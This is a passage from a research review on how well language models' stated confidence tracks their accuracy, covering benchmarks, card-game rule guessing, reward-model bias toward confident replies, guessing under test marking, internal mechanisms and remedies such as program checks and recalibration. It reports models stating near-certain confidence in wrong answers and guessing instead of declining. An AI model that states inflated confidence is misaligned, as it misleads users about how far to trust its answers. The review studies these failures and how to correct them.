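Confidence was least informative in formal reasoning, which includes mathematics and is the group closest to rule-following, but the difference from natural science was negligible. After correction for the number of comparisons, the only reliable result is that applied subjects had a higher AUROC than formal reasoning, science, social subjects and the humanities. The data therefore don't show that confidence is less informative in formal reasoning than in, for example, factual recall. Difficulty doesn't explain the order in any simple way, because the models were least accurate on the applied questions, where their confidence was most informative.

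AUROC varied much more across models than across subjects. Over all questions, it was 0.498 for Gemma 3 1B, which is chance, and 0.806 for Claude Opus 4.6. A newer model can have a higher AUROC because its confidence is a better warning of errors or because it makes fewer errors. Cacioli separates these explanations by looking at questions that the older model got wrong with high confidence. Claude Opus 4.5 still got many of Opus 4.1's questions of this kind wrong, but average confidence in those answers fell from 89% to 81%, so its confidence had become a better warning. Google's Gemma 4 31B correctly answered 83% of the questions that Gemma 3 27B had got wrong with high confidence. However, its stated confidence still averaged 91% on the 32 questions that only the newer Gemma got wrong, so it made fewer errors but its confidence was hardly a better warning of them.

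This study was later corrected for a measurement error. When Cacioli's program could not find a confidence number in a reply, it entered 50. It did this for 980 of the 1,500 replies from OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B, and the first version of the paper reported the model as unusual, with confidence barely better than chance (an AUROC of 0.530). Without the inserted 50s, the AUROC is 0.800.

Twenty of the models also took a separate test that asked them to keep or withdraw each answer. Their AUROC on that test did not correlate with their AUROC on MMLU. A model's ability to flag its own errors may therefore differ between formats, so results from exam questions are a weak guide to how well its confidence tracks its accuracy in a card game or a formatting task.

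### Working out a hidden rule

Hidden-rule games add a further source of error, because a guess can fit all the evidence so far and still be wrong. *Can LLMs Play the Game of Science?* (Louapre, 2026) adapts the card game Eleusis into a single-player test. A secret rule, such as "colours must alternate", determines which cards the game accepts. On each turn the model plays a card, is told whether the game accepts it, writes its best guess at the rule and rates its confidence from 0 to 10, where 7 means a 70% chance of being right. It can also make the guess official. The model has 30 turns, and it loses one point for each turn of delay and two for each wrong official guess.

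Louapre tested 11 models, one of them at two reasoning settings, which makes 12 entries. Each entry played 26 rules three times, with a different shuffle of the cards each time.

To mark a guess, a second language model translates it into code. The program then plays 100 random continuations of the game and checks whether the guess and the true rule accept the same cards. A guess can therefore be correct even if it is worded differently from the true rule or is equivalent to it only in the current game. For example, if the rule is "same colour as the previous card" and the first card was red, the game will only ever accept red cards, so "only red cards" counts as correct. Extra conditions make a guess wrong if they change which cards it accepts. In one game the true rule was that ranks repeat in pairs. Claude Haiku 4.5 included this in its guess but added restrictions on suits and on how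 often a rank could appear, so the guess was marked wrong.

All 12 entries were overconfident. When they stated 80% confidence, their guesses were often right only about 20% of the time. GPT-5.2 was the best calibrated, though still slightly overconfident. Claude Opus 4.5 was clearly overconfident despite having the highest score.

The 20% figure is for guesses on individual turns, and it differs greatly from the share of games solved. GPT-5.2 eventually solved 95% of its games. A game ends when the model makes a correct official guess, so a model that commits quickly contributes only one or two correct high-confidence turns per game, while a model stuck on a wrong idea can keep adding wrong ones until turn 30. This way of counting probably lowers the success rate at each confidence level. It may also inflate GPT-5.2's rate, because the model waited an average of 3.5 turns after finding the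 right rule before guessing it officially, which added correct turns.

The rules varied greatly in difficulty. Every entry found "only red cards" in every game, but they found the rule that ranks rise after a red card and fall after a black one in 14% of games. Louapre doesn't report calibration separately for easy and hard rules, so the results can't show whether there is a hard-easy effect.

Under the scoring system, a well-calibrated player should make a guess official once its confidence passes 67%. Most models waited until their stated confidence reached 80% or 90%, which reduced the consequences of their overconfidence.

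Louapre notes that the test used only one prompt, that three games per rule leave some estimates noisy, and that no people played for comparison. The models date from 2025, so this is some of the more recent evidence on explicit rules. It shows a wide gap between confidence and accuracy at a stated confidence of 80%, but does not directly cover confidence above 90%.

*Confident at the moment of action* (2026) reports an even starker result from another game, though from a much smaller sample. It records what a model believes about hidden information separately from the move it makes. Only 1 of the 62 captures that one model made with high stated confidence was correct. Four other set-ups showed a weaker form of the same pattern. The hidden information may have been impossible to work out, because none of the prediction methods tried in the study reliably beat a uniform guess when the rules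 didn't determine the answer. If so, the model should have stated low confidence.

### Finding every solution

In some rule-based tasks, the model must find every correct solution. Guan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence*, used two such tasks. In one, the model must list every timetable that avoids clashes between teachers, rooms and times. In the other, it must list every subset of a given set of numbers that adds up to a target. For the numbers 8, 14, 16, 18, 22, 25, 38, 40, 45 and 48 and a target of 62, there are five solutions, including 14 + 48 and 8 + 16 + 38. A program had found all the solutions in advance, so the researchers could measure recall, the share of solutions that the model listed.

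One study compared three models that reason briefly before answering (GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off) with three that reason at length (o4-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode on). After each answer, the model rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

On timetables, all three brief reasoners had an expected calibration error (ECE) above 0.78. The study describes these models as highly confident with low recall, so an ECE that large means they stated confidence of roughly 80% or more while finding less than about a fifth of the solutions. Their confidence stayed high as the problems got harder and recall fell. Long reasoning helped. The long reasoners' confidence fell as difficulty rose, and o4-mini's ECE was below 0.10, but the two open models still had an ECE above 0.56. Qwen3-8B with reasoning on found only 10% of the timetables, and its ECE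 was 0.77.

However, the confidence question was ambiguous. The model had to rate its confidence "in the proposed answer", which could mean confidence that the solutions it listed were correct or that the list was complete. With reasoning on, 86% of the subsets Qwen3-8B listed were correct, but it found only 21% of all the correct subsets. A confidence of 90% would therefore be 4 points too high under the first reading and about 70 points too high under the second. The task was to find every solution, so completeness is the natural reading, but a clearer question would remove the ambiguity.

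Comparing confidence with recall also gives models partial credit for incomplete lists. A list with nine of ten solutions has a recall of 90%, although the claim that it is complete is false. If Guan and colleagues had counted only complete lists as correct, accuracy would have been lower and measured overconfidence higher.

Merging the timetables from 32 attempts by Qwen3-8B raised recall from 10% to 50%. Basing confidence on how often each timetable appeared lowered ECE only from 0.77 to 0.64, so the confidence was still unreliable.

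### Newer models and longer reasoning

The newer results don't all show overconfidence. *ConfidenceBench* covers spatial puzzles, precise calculation, recall of exact words and questions nobody could answer without special access. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types. Nearly all the models were accurate and well calibrated on the calculations, the part closest to a rule-following task. One sample problem is to take the third decimal digit of √867, multiply it by √456 and round the result to the nearest whole number.

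Newer models did not always score better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest Google models in the test, had by far the worst Brier score, at 0.367. Nearly all its confidence ratings were either close to 25%, the chance of guessing correctly among four options, or between 80% and 100%. It was badly overconfident on the spatial and word questions. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same generation.

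GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, and was about the same (0.121) at high effort. Since the Brier score also depends on accuracy, part of the improvement may have come from better answers.

On logic problems, longer reasoning can make confidence less well calibrated. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for their confidence before and after they solved each problem. Before solving logic problems, GPT-5.4 had an ECE of 0.483. Claude Sonnet 4.6's ECE rose from 0.341 before solving them to 0.472 after. Its AUROC also worsened, from 0.767 to 0.695. *Beyond Calibration* attributes this to reasoning that creates false certainty. On trivia questions, ECE was lower and changed less.

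*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found a similar effect by looking only at questions that models got wrong at every level of reasoning effort. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so ECE equals average confidence. From low to high effort, average confidence rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and by 2 for a Claude model. The comparison leaves out every question that extra effort helped a model solve, so it doesn't contradict the benefits of reasoning elsewhere.

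Stated confidence can still far exceed accuracy on problems at the limit of a model's ability. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometry that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving. Its average estimate was 61.7%, and it settled 10.3%. Choosing conjectures by the model's own estimates favours those where it overestimates its chances, so the gap would probably be smaller if someone else had picked them. Research mathematics is also far harder than following a word limit or a card-game rule, where the best current models make few mistakes.

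## Why the stated number stays high when the answer is wrong

A model's stated confidence can be too high because of the text it learned from, the way developers rewarded and tested it, or the way it computes the number. Several of these explanations may apply to the same model, and none of them accounts for all the evidence.

### Imitating people

People usually attach a number to a claim to stress it, as in "I'm 95% sure I locked the door". When they are in real doubt, they are more likely to write "no idea" or nothing, so they rarely write that they are 37% sure. A model trained to predict such text would therefore give "95" a higher probability than "37" when asked how confident it is, whether or not its answer was right.

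This explanation fits the replies well. Models tend to give round numbers near the top of the scale, and in Dai and Wang's study they kept giving them after the researchers changed what the numbers meant. It also fits Lin and colleagues' experiment, in which GPT-3 learned its general level of confidence from the labels in its training examples. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found poorly calibrated percentages even in base models, which have learned only by predicting text.

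This evidence for imitation is all indirect. No published study seems to have tested imitation, for example by changing the confidence statements in a model's training text and retraining it. Imitation also doesn't explain the large differences between models. On the logic games in Michael and colleagues' study, average stated confidence ranged from 64% to nearly 100% across models, although developers train their models on broadly similar text.

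### Rewarding confident replies

To train a chatbot on human preferences, developers show people pairs of replies and have them choose the better one in each. They then train a second model, called a reward model, to score the chosen reply higher than the rejected one, and adjust the chatbot so that its replies get higher scores. Anything that raises the score becomes more common in the chatbot's replies, even if nobody intended it.

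Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether a high confidence score raises a reply's reward. They took pairs of replies from a public test set for reward models and added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to each reply. When two replies were identical except for this line, the reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the one with a score of 7 to 10 than to the one with a score of 0 to 3, whether the reply was good or bad. When the worse reply in a pair had the high score and the better one had the low score, the reward models gave the worse reply the higher reward much more often than before.

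A likely reason is that the response pairs used to train reward models rarely include confidence scores. A reward model therefore has few examples from which to learn that a confidence score of 9 after a wrong answer is worse than a score of 2.

The effect on chatbots is less clear. On a set of common-sense questions, two models gave a broad range of confidence scores before training on preferences and mostly high scores afterwards. But Leng and colleagues' results for Llama 3 8B on two other tasks show that near-certainty can appear before that training. The table gives the model's accuracy and average stated confidence when it answered without writing out any reasoning. The confidence figures are accuracy plus expected calibration error (ECE), which equals average stated confidence exactly if the model was overconfident at every confidence level.

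| Stage of training | Arithmetic problems: accuracy | Arithmetic problems: confidence | Counting objects: accuracy | Counting objects: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 12% | 98% | 48% | 99% |
| After ordinary reward training | 11% | 99% | 49% | 100% |
| After reward training that included requests for confidence | 10% | 100% | 50% | 100% |

The model's stated confidence was almost always at the maximum before any reward training, so the reward could hardly have raised it further. Based on the figures in the last row, the model appears to have given every answer the maximum confidence score, right or wrong.

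On the other four question sets, ordinary reward training slightly reduced Llama's ECE, by 0.02 to 0.04. It therefore harmed this model's calibration on only two of the six sets, although Leng and colleagues describe such training as harmful to calibration. Reward training that included requests for confidence did more harm, raising ECE on five of the six. This makes sense because the reward model can favor high confidence scores only in replies that contain a score.

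The best evidence that the preference causes some overconfidence comes from an experiment that removed it. Training the reward model to prefer low scores on bad replies gave Llama a lower expected calibration error (ECE) on all six sets than ordinary reward training did. On object counting, however, ECE fell only from 0.508 to 0.479.

### Marking that favours guesses

Developers also judge their models by test scores, and most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that this teaches models to guess, because declining never scores higher than guessing. A model with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average by answering and none by declining.

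Suppose a test has 100 questions with four options each. Two models can correctly answer the same 60 questions but have no basis for answering the other 40. One guesses at random on those 40 and gets ten right, while the other outputs "I don't know" for each.

| Marking scheme | Model that guesses | Model that declines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point if right, 0 otherwise | 70 | 60 |
| 1 point if right, −3 if wrong, 0 for "I don't know" | −20 | 60 |

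The second scheme comes from a formula in the same paper. If a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above *t*, the penalty for a mistake should be *t*/(1 − *t*) points. For a threshold of 75%, that is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper mistakenly gives 2.) An answer with a 75% chance of being right then earns 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3, or zero points on average, the same as declining.

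The argument applies to rule-following because IFEval, like eight of the nine other popular tests the paper reviews, uses the first kind of marking. A model that replies "I can't reliably avoid the letter 'e'" fails the check, as does one that tries and uses the letter.

Models may also guess when the prompt asks them to answer only if they know. In one test, several models were asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", with the instruction "If you know, just say the number with no commentary". The correct answer is 1, but DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials, and other chatbots gave answers as high as 7. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, got the correct answer by spelling out the word letter by letter.

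AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, shows how much guessing varies among recent models. Its "hallucination rate" is how often a model guesses instead of declining when it doesn't answer correctly. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 24 wrong and declines 16, its rate is 24/40, or 60%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Artificial Analysis' October 2026 article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

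A rate of 4% shows that developers can train a model to decline to answer. GPT-6.2 Astra had a high rate but the second-highest accuracy on the same test, after Claude Fable 5.2, so a high rate doesn't mean that a model knows little.

These figures measure guessing, not stated confidence. A model could guess at every question and honestly state 25% each time. Ordinary tests don't score the stated number, so they neither reward nor penalise a high one. The way tests are marked therefore explains why a model gives wrong answers when it should have declined, but doesn't by itself explain why it states 95% confidence.

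### What happens inside the model

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that raise its stated confidence, and then altered them. A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and a block that transforms the information at each token. The researchers used two small models, Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B, which answered factual questions and then stated their confidence from 0 to 99.

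To find the components responsible, the researchers took questions that a model had got wrong with high confidence and replaced its answer with the correct one, leaving the rest of the conversation unchanged. In some cases the model's confidence then fell sharply, so it was more confident in its own mistake than in the correct answer. The researchers compared the model's internal activity in the two versions and identified a small group of components, mostly in the middle and later layers. For Qwen, eight of the ten most important components on one question set were also in the top ten on the other two.

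Zhao and colleagues then had the models state their confidence again, but altered the outputs of these ten components just before the number. In one experiment, they replaced each component's output with its average from conversations that contained the correct answer. In another, they shifted the output by an adjustable amount. The table gives the ECE on PopQA, a set of trivia questions.

| Model | Unaltered | Output replaced | Output shifted, best setting |
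|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.492 | 0.295 | 0.111 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.570 | 0.018 | 0.020 |

This shows that a few components cause much of the excess confidence on these questions. The altered models may still be no better at recognising their mistakes, since expected calibration error can fall even if right and wrong answers get the same stated confidence.

The number may already be too high before anyone asks for it. Kumaran and colleagues found that an evaluation of the answer forms inside the model just after the answer ends. They confirmed this by moving internal activity from the line break after a low-confidence answer to the line break after a high-confidence answer to a different question. Stated confidence in the second answer fell, although that question and answer hadn't changed. Moving activity between two high-confidence answers had no such effect. Further tests suggested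 that the model retrieves this stored evaluation when it states a number, rather than going back to the question and answer.

The stored evaluation contains more information than the stated number. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B answer about 7,200 trivia questions, state its confidence, and then judge whether each answer was right. It marked 98% of its right answers as right, but also 68% of its wrong ones.

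The researchers then tried to predict which wrong answers the model would reject. A simple classifier that used the model's internal activity just after the answer ranked a rejected answer below an approved one about 96% of the time. The best prediction from stated confidence and token probability did so about 72% of the time. So part of the problem is that the stated number doesn't reflect all the information the model has about an error. But the internal signal didn't help with many errors either, because the model later approved most of its wrong answers.

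### Certainty as the default

*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) tested a small model, Qwen3 4B, on 450 short stories that depend on logic and not on facts. For example, a pencil is in the red, white or blue box, but it isn't in the white box, and the model is asked whether it is in the blue box. The story doesn't settle the question, so the model should express doubt. In a third of the stories, an extra clue settles the answer, such as that the pencil isn't in the red box either, and the model should be certain.

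The model was nearly always certain when it should have been. When it should have expressed doubt, the result depended on how it had to reply:

| Way of expressing doubt | Wrongly certain |
|---|---|
| A word such as "might" in place of "is" | 14% |
| "I don't know" | 27% |
| A score below 5 on a scale from 1 to 5 | 80% |

The model could often detect that the evidence was incomplete, since it wrote "might" for most of these stories, yet it gave the top score in 80% of them. The wording and the score are not quite comparable, because the model had to give the score without first writing an answer, and a 5 could reasonably mean "I am certain that the story doesn't settle it".

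Mazzaccara and colleagues also examined what produced these replies and found no separate mechanism for certainty. Wording such as "is" came from general activity present in both kinds of story, while "might" depended on a small set of internal signals that overrode this default. If those signals were too weak, the model expressed certainty.

The researchers tested this by strengthening the 20 most important of the signals that produce "might". At two and a half times their normal strength, 32 of 34 sentences that had wrongly expressed certainty expressed doubt instead. At three times, 30 of 82 wrong answers became "I don't know". But only one of 241 confidence scores of 5, the top score, fell. The model already gave "5" a probability of about 95% in these cases, and the signals were too weak to change it. The result comes from one small model with its reasoning mode off, but it suggests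 that a model can express doubt in words and still state a number that doesn't reflect it.

### Readiness to commit

A model's internal activity at any point is a list of thousands of numbers. Researchers describe a signal such as "this answer is right" as a direction, meaning a combination of those numbers that rises and falls with the signal. If two directions are at right angles, changing one signal doesn't change the other. Miao and Ungar found that the directions for accuracy and stated confidence were almost at right angles in three small models. In a space with thousands of dimensions, any two unrelated directions are nearly at right angles, so this means only that the two signals have little in common.

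Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, proposes that stated confidence measures how ready a model is to stand by its answer. In the experiment, each model first answered a question and stated its confidence. Later it was shown its answer again and had to choose between showing it to an imaginary user and replying "I don't know". The model wasn't told about this choice until after it had stated its confidence.

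The main comparison covered four models without reasoning, on two sets of multiple-choice questions. Stated confidence was a weak guide to whether an answer was right. When models gave it as a number, its AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.68, where 0.5 is chance. The AUROC for predicting whether the model would stand by its answer was typically about 0.20 higher. For confidence in words, the typical difference was 0.13. Token probability, after adjustment on earlier questions, predicted correctness and standing by the answer about equally well, with a typical difference of 0.02. The comparison for numbers excludes one model on one question set because it stated 100 more than 98% of the time.

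One objection to this interpretation is that stated confidence may be just a poor estimate of correctness, and the model keeps any answer whose estimate is high enough. Stated confidence would then predict the model's choice better than it predicted correctness, even though it contained nothing but that estimate. Kumaran tested this by removing the part of stated confidence that token probability could account for. The remainder still predicted the choice but barely predicted correctness. This answers the objection well, but only to the extent that token probability captures the model's evidence for its answer.

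The internal activity of two Gemma models supports the same conclusion. Activity just after an answer indicated whether the model would later stand by that answer, and the direction for this choice was roughly perpendicular to the direction for correctness. In the newer model, Gemma 4, shifting the activity along a direction for stated confidence also changed whether the model stood by its answer. Four reasoning models showed the same pattern in their replies.

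A model's readiness to stand by its answers could be the step missing from the marking explanation. If tests teach a model to answer every question, it will be ready to stand by nearly every answer it gives. If its stated confidence reflects that readiness, the number will be high whether the answer is right or wrong. Nobody has tested this combined explanation, for example by changing how a model is marked in training and measuring the effect on its stated confidence.

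### Knowledge of its own abilities

Stated confidence might also be too high because a model can't tell which tasks it is bad at. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models whether they could answer questions on general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific programming. The models replied yes or no rather than giving a percentage.

Moran and Whiting compared models in pairs to test whether a model knew its own abilities. Suppose Claude replies that it can solve a problem and Gemini replies that it can't. If each has some knowledge of its own abilities, Claude should do better on such problems, and Gemini should do better when the replies are reversed. After adjusting for some models being better overall, they found almost no such relationship across the pairs. A model's reply was about as informative about another model's performance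 as about its own.

On questions of fact and law, the models mostly agreed about which questions looked hard but differed in how readily they answered yes. Their shared judgement of difficulty matched their performance mainly on questions that every model found trivial or impossible. If models choose confidence percentages in the same way, a model will state high confidence whenever a task looks easy, even if that model is weak at it. That would also help explain the hard-easy effect.

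Mathematics seemed to be an exception because reasoning models were working out the problem before they replied, as their written output showed. This let them answer without any special knowledge of their abilities, and models can use the same method for any rule they can check. However, most of the questions came before the model attempted the task, so this study doesn't show how well a model can judge a finished answer.

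### Longer reasoning

Writing out more steps before answering may lower a model's confidence by exposing a mistake, or raise it by adding arguments for a wrong answer. Researchers have found evidence of both.

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models on six sets of questions, two of them mathematical. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons. Higher accuracy doesn't fully explain this. On trivia, Qwen2.5 32B and a reasoning model built from it were right 72% and 73% of the time, but expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.129 for the ordinary model and 0.042 for the reasoning model. The published results for two of the six reasoning models are identical to three decimal places, which may be a copying error, so the count of 33 is a little uncertain.

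The improvement seems to come from the reasoning the models wrote. Calibration was better the later the researchers cut that reasoning off, and it got worse when they removed the passages in which a model considered alternatives or reversed an earlier step. Telling a model to reason about its confidence helped much less.

Training on reasoning may not help on every kind of task. *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) found that it improved stated confidence on tasks that require reasoning, but that small models then replied "I don't know" less often to factual questions. The models also stated higher confidence after shorter reasoning, perhaps because easy questions need fewer steps. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found no consistent link between the length of reasoning and confidence, and traced changes in confidence to certain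 words in the reasoning.

*Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) reports that models became more confident when they reasoned before choosing an option, and that the increase was larger when the option was wrong. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* also found that confidence rose with reasoning on questions that models got wrong at every level of effort.

*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) suggests that reasoning towards a conclusion makes that conclusion a natural continuation of the text, whether or not it is true. In the experiment, models that process images and text answered a question, reasoned further and answered again, with all the earlier text still in view. After one round, the models gave their previous answer a probability close to 100%, although they weren't becoming more accurate. The experiment measured token probability, and stated confidence may behave differently.

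Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, found that models became more overconfident as they had more room to reason about statements on climate and health. But the models were judging how confident experts are in each statement, which differs from confidence in their own answers. The task also depended on knowledge of the evidence. Accuracy was 48.7% for reasoning models and 89.3% when a model could search for relevant documents.

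*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) offers a more general theory called hypothesis lock-in. In this theory, the first few reasoning steps commit the model to an answer, later steps build on them, and confidence grows because the text is consistent. In one example that fits the theory, Llama 3.1 8B gave the same wrong answer to a logic problem with 100% confidence, both without reasoning and after two or three sentences of it. Confident mistakes were especially common in counting, sets and spatial puzzles.

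However, the study's overall results suggest the opposite. From no reasoning to the longest reasoning, the model's accuracy rose from 46% to 74% and its overconfidence fell from 49 points to 25. The study relies on expected calibration error (ECE) rising and then falling, but its ECE figures can't be right. The lowest is 0.015, at a setting where overconfidence was 24.5 points (0.245), and ECE can't be smaller than overconfidence. The test also had only 47 questions, and just 42% of the replies were usable.

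Longer reasoning can reduce a model's overall overconfidence while increasing its confidence in wrong answers. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 problems with brief reasoning and states 90% confidence each time, so it is overconfident by 40 points. With longer reasoning, it solves 75 and states 95% each time, which reduces its overconfidence to 20 points. But it now states 95% on the 25 problems it still gets wrong, up from 90%. Longer reasoning would therefore look helpful in a study of all 100 problems but harmful in a study of only those 25. The overall result matters more to someone choosing a model, while the result on wrong answers matters more to someone deciding whether to believe a particular answer.

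### Which explanations apply to rules

The evidence for several of these explanations comes from factual or general exam questions. Zhao and colleagues altered their models while the models answered trivia and exam questions. Kumaran's study of commitment used similar material, and AA-Omniscience tests only knowledge. Kumaran and colleagues' work on the stored evaluation used mostly trivia, with some mathematics. None of these studies asked a model to rate how well it had followed an instruction about form, such as avoiding the letter "e", and nobody has tested imitation directly on either facts or rules.

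The marking explanation applies to rule-following, since IFEval gives no credit for declining, but it concerns whether a model attempts an answer, not how much confidence it states. The closest tests of stated confidence are Leng and colleagues' counting and arithmetic problems and Mazzaccara and colleagues' logic stories. In both, small models gave confidence scores at or near the maximum almost by default, and those scores were hard to shift. On the counting and arithmetic problems, Llama 3 8B's average confidence stayed above 90% even after the researchers corrected the reward. This suggests that reward bias is at most part of the explanation for such tasks.

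Reasoning can help more with rules than with facts, because a model can use the extra steps to check its text. Yoon and colleagues found improvements on mathematics, and Guan and colleagues found that confidence dropped on harder timetables. Both findings are consistent with this. Reasoning can still make a model more confident in a mistake if it uses the steps to argue about what a rule means instead of checking the text against it.

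## How to correct the stated number or replace it

Anyone can check a reply against its rule or change how the model is asked for its confidence. Recalibration requires a set of marked answers, repeated sampling requires a budget for extra replies, and training requires access to the model. For rule-following tasks, the simplest remedy, checking the reply, is often the best, because a short program can check many kinds of rule.

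### Check the rule with a program

When a program can test a rule, its result should replace the model's stated confidence. If the program finds an "e" in a text that should have none, the text breaks the rule whether the model stated 95% or 20%. Even a perfectly calibrated 95% means only that 95% of replies given that number are right, so it can't establish whether a particular reply is.

The program can also trigger another attempt. If a model obeys a rule 60% of the time and its attempts are independent, at least one of three attempts will obey it 94% of the time (1 − 0.4³). The real figure will probably be lower, since Dong and colleagues found that failures cluster in certain prompts. The program identifies the prompts that still have no valid reply, so a person can handle them.

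Rules about meaning are harder to check. Suppose a company wants a reply to a customer that has at most 100 words, gives the refund deadline, answers the customer's question and sounds friendly. A program can count the words and search for the date, but it will also pass a reply that has the right date in a false sentence. It can't tell whether the reply answers the question or sounds friendly. A second language model can judge both, but it may be too lenient, as GPT-4o was when it passed three times as many replies as the checking programs did.

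It is still worth asking the model for its confidence here, as long as the question covers only what the program can't test, for example, "How likely is it that this reply answers the customer's question and sounds friendly?" Relevance needs to be checked even when the request doesn't mention it, as the useless reply of five numbers showed.

For a logic puzzle, a program can check a proposed timetable against the conditions if they are correctly translated into code. If a language model does the translation, it may misread a condition the same way in both the code and its answer, and the program will then accept the wrong answer. When the rule is hidden, a program can rule out a guess that conflicts with the examples seen so far, but a wrong guess may still fit all of them.

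### Change the question

When no program can do the job, the next easiest remedy is to change the prompt. Options include presenting the answer as the user's own, showing the model alternative answers, and asking for its confidence before it answers.

*Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) tested nine models on three sets of factual questions, first with free answers and then with four options to choose from. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, GPT-4o's expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.450 to 0.037 with the options, and GPT-4o mini's from 0.750 to 0.320.

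Most of this improvement came from better answers. One of the four options was always correct, and the prompt stated this. GPT-4o mini's accuracy rose from 8% to 47%, while its average stated confidence (estimated as accuracy plus ECE) fell only from about 83% to 79%. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that showing a model alternatives makes it more cautious. In practice, someone who doesn't know the answer also can't guarantee that the options include it.

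On TriviaQA, an easier set, the options made calibration worse for two of the largest models. ECE rose from 0.071 to 0.083 for GPT-4o and from 0.025 to 0.048 for GPT-4 Turbo. Chhikara suggests that the options inflated their confidence, but that can't fully explain GPT-4o's result. GPT-4o got 95.6% of these questions right, so overconfidence could account for less than 5 of the 8.3 points, and the rest must come from underconfidence.

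Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, showed three models ten exam questions at a time and asked each model how many it could answer correctly. The models answered the questions in a separate request. The table compares the ECE from this method with the ECE from the ordinary method, which asks for an answer and a confidence in the same request.

| Questions | Llama 3 70B | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
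|---|---|---|---|
| Expert chemistry | 0.507 → 0.222 | 0.518 → 0.217 | 0.485 → 0.161 |
| College chemistry | 0.299 → 0.060 | 0.359 → 0.090 | 0.311 → 0.210 |
| High-school biology | 0.021 → 0.103 | 0.023 → 0.113 | 0.029 → 0.061 |
| College biology | 0.014 → 0.171 | 0.042 → 0.171 | 0.040 → 0.036 |
| Average of all nine sets | 0.270 → 0.145 | 0.332 → 0.138 | 0.232 → 0.132 |

The paper swaps the averages for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o, so it reports a 58.4% reduction in ECE for GPT-4o when the correct figure is about 43%. The last row therefore gives averages recalculated from the results for each set.

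The method helped on hard questions but mostly made things worse on biology questions, which the models answered correctly about 90% of the time. For Llama and Claude, it seems to have worked largely by lowering confidence on all questions. Their estimates varied little with difficulty, so lowering them brought them closer to the models' accuracy on hard questions and further from it on easy ones.

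Part of GPT-4o's improvement came from asking about ten questions together. Its average ECE fell from 0.232 to 0.179 when it answered ten questions and then estimated how many it had got right. Leaving out the answers reduced it further, to 0.132. An estimate of six correct out of ten doesn't identify the four wrong answers, so it can help someone decide whether to give a model a certain kind of task, but not whether to accept a particular reply.

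### Recalibrate on marked answers

Someone with a few hundred answers marked right or wrong can keep the prompt and recalibrate, replacing each stated confidence with the accuracy measured at that level. In the earlier example of 100 answers, 95% becomes 50%, 90% becomes 40% and 60% becomes 20%. For comparison, the last column of the table repeats the figures for the model that always states 45%.

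| | As stated | Recalibrated | 45% every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.455 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.447 | 0.239 | 0.2475 |
| AUROC | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.50 |

The ECE falls to zero because each number now equals the accuracy of its group. The Brier score falls to 0.239, the part called refinement, because the part due to miscalibration is gone. AUROC stays the same because the answers are still ranked in the same order. But the recalibrated numbers are hardly more informative than stating 45% for every answer, as the small difference in Brier score shows.

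Recalibration can change how answers rank by confidence if accuracy doesn't rise with stated confidence. Suppose the model had been right on 12 of the 20 answers (60%) it gave at 90% confidence. Recalibration would then rank those answers above the ones at 95%, which were right only half the time. With so few answers, this reversal could easily be due to chance. A common solution is to merge the two groups and replace both stated numbers with their joint accuracy, 47 out of 90, or 52%.

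The ECE is guaranteed to be zero here because the translation is tested on the same answers that were used to set it, so a proper test needs new answers. Suppose the model answers another 100 questions of the same kind and is right on 33 of the 70 where it states 95% confidence, 9 of the 20 at 90% and 4 of the 10 at 60%. The ECE of the recalibrated numbers is then 0.7 × 0.029 + 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.20, or 0.05. Chance could produce an error of that size, so this result would support the translation. The recalibrated figure for 60% would still be doubtful because it is based on very few answers.

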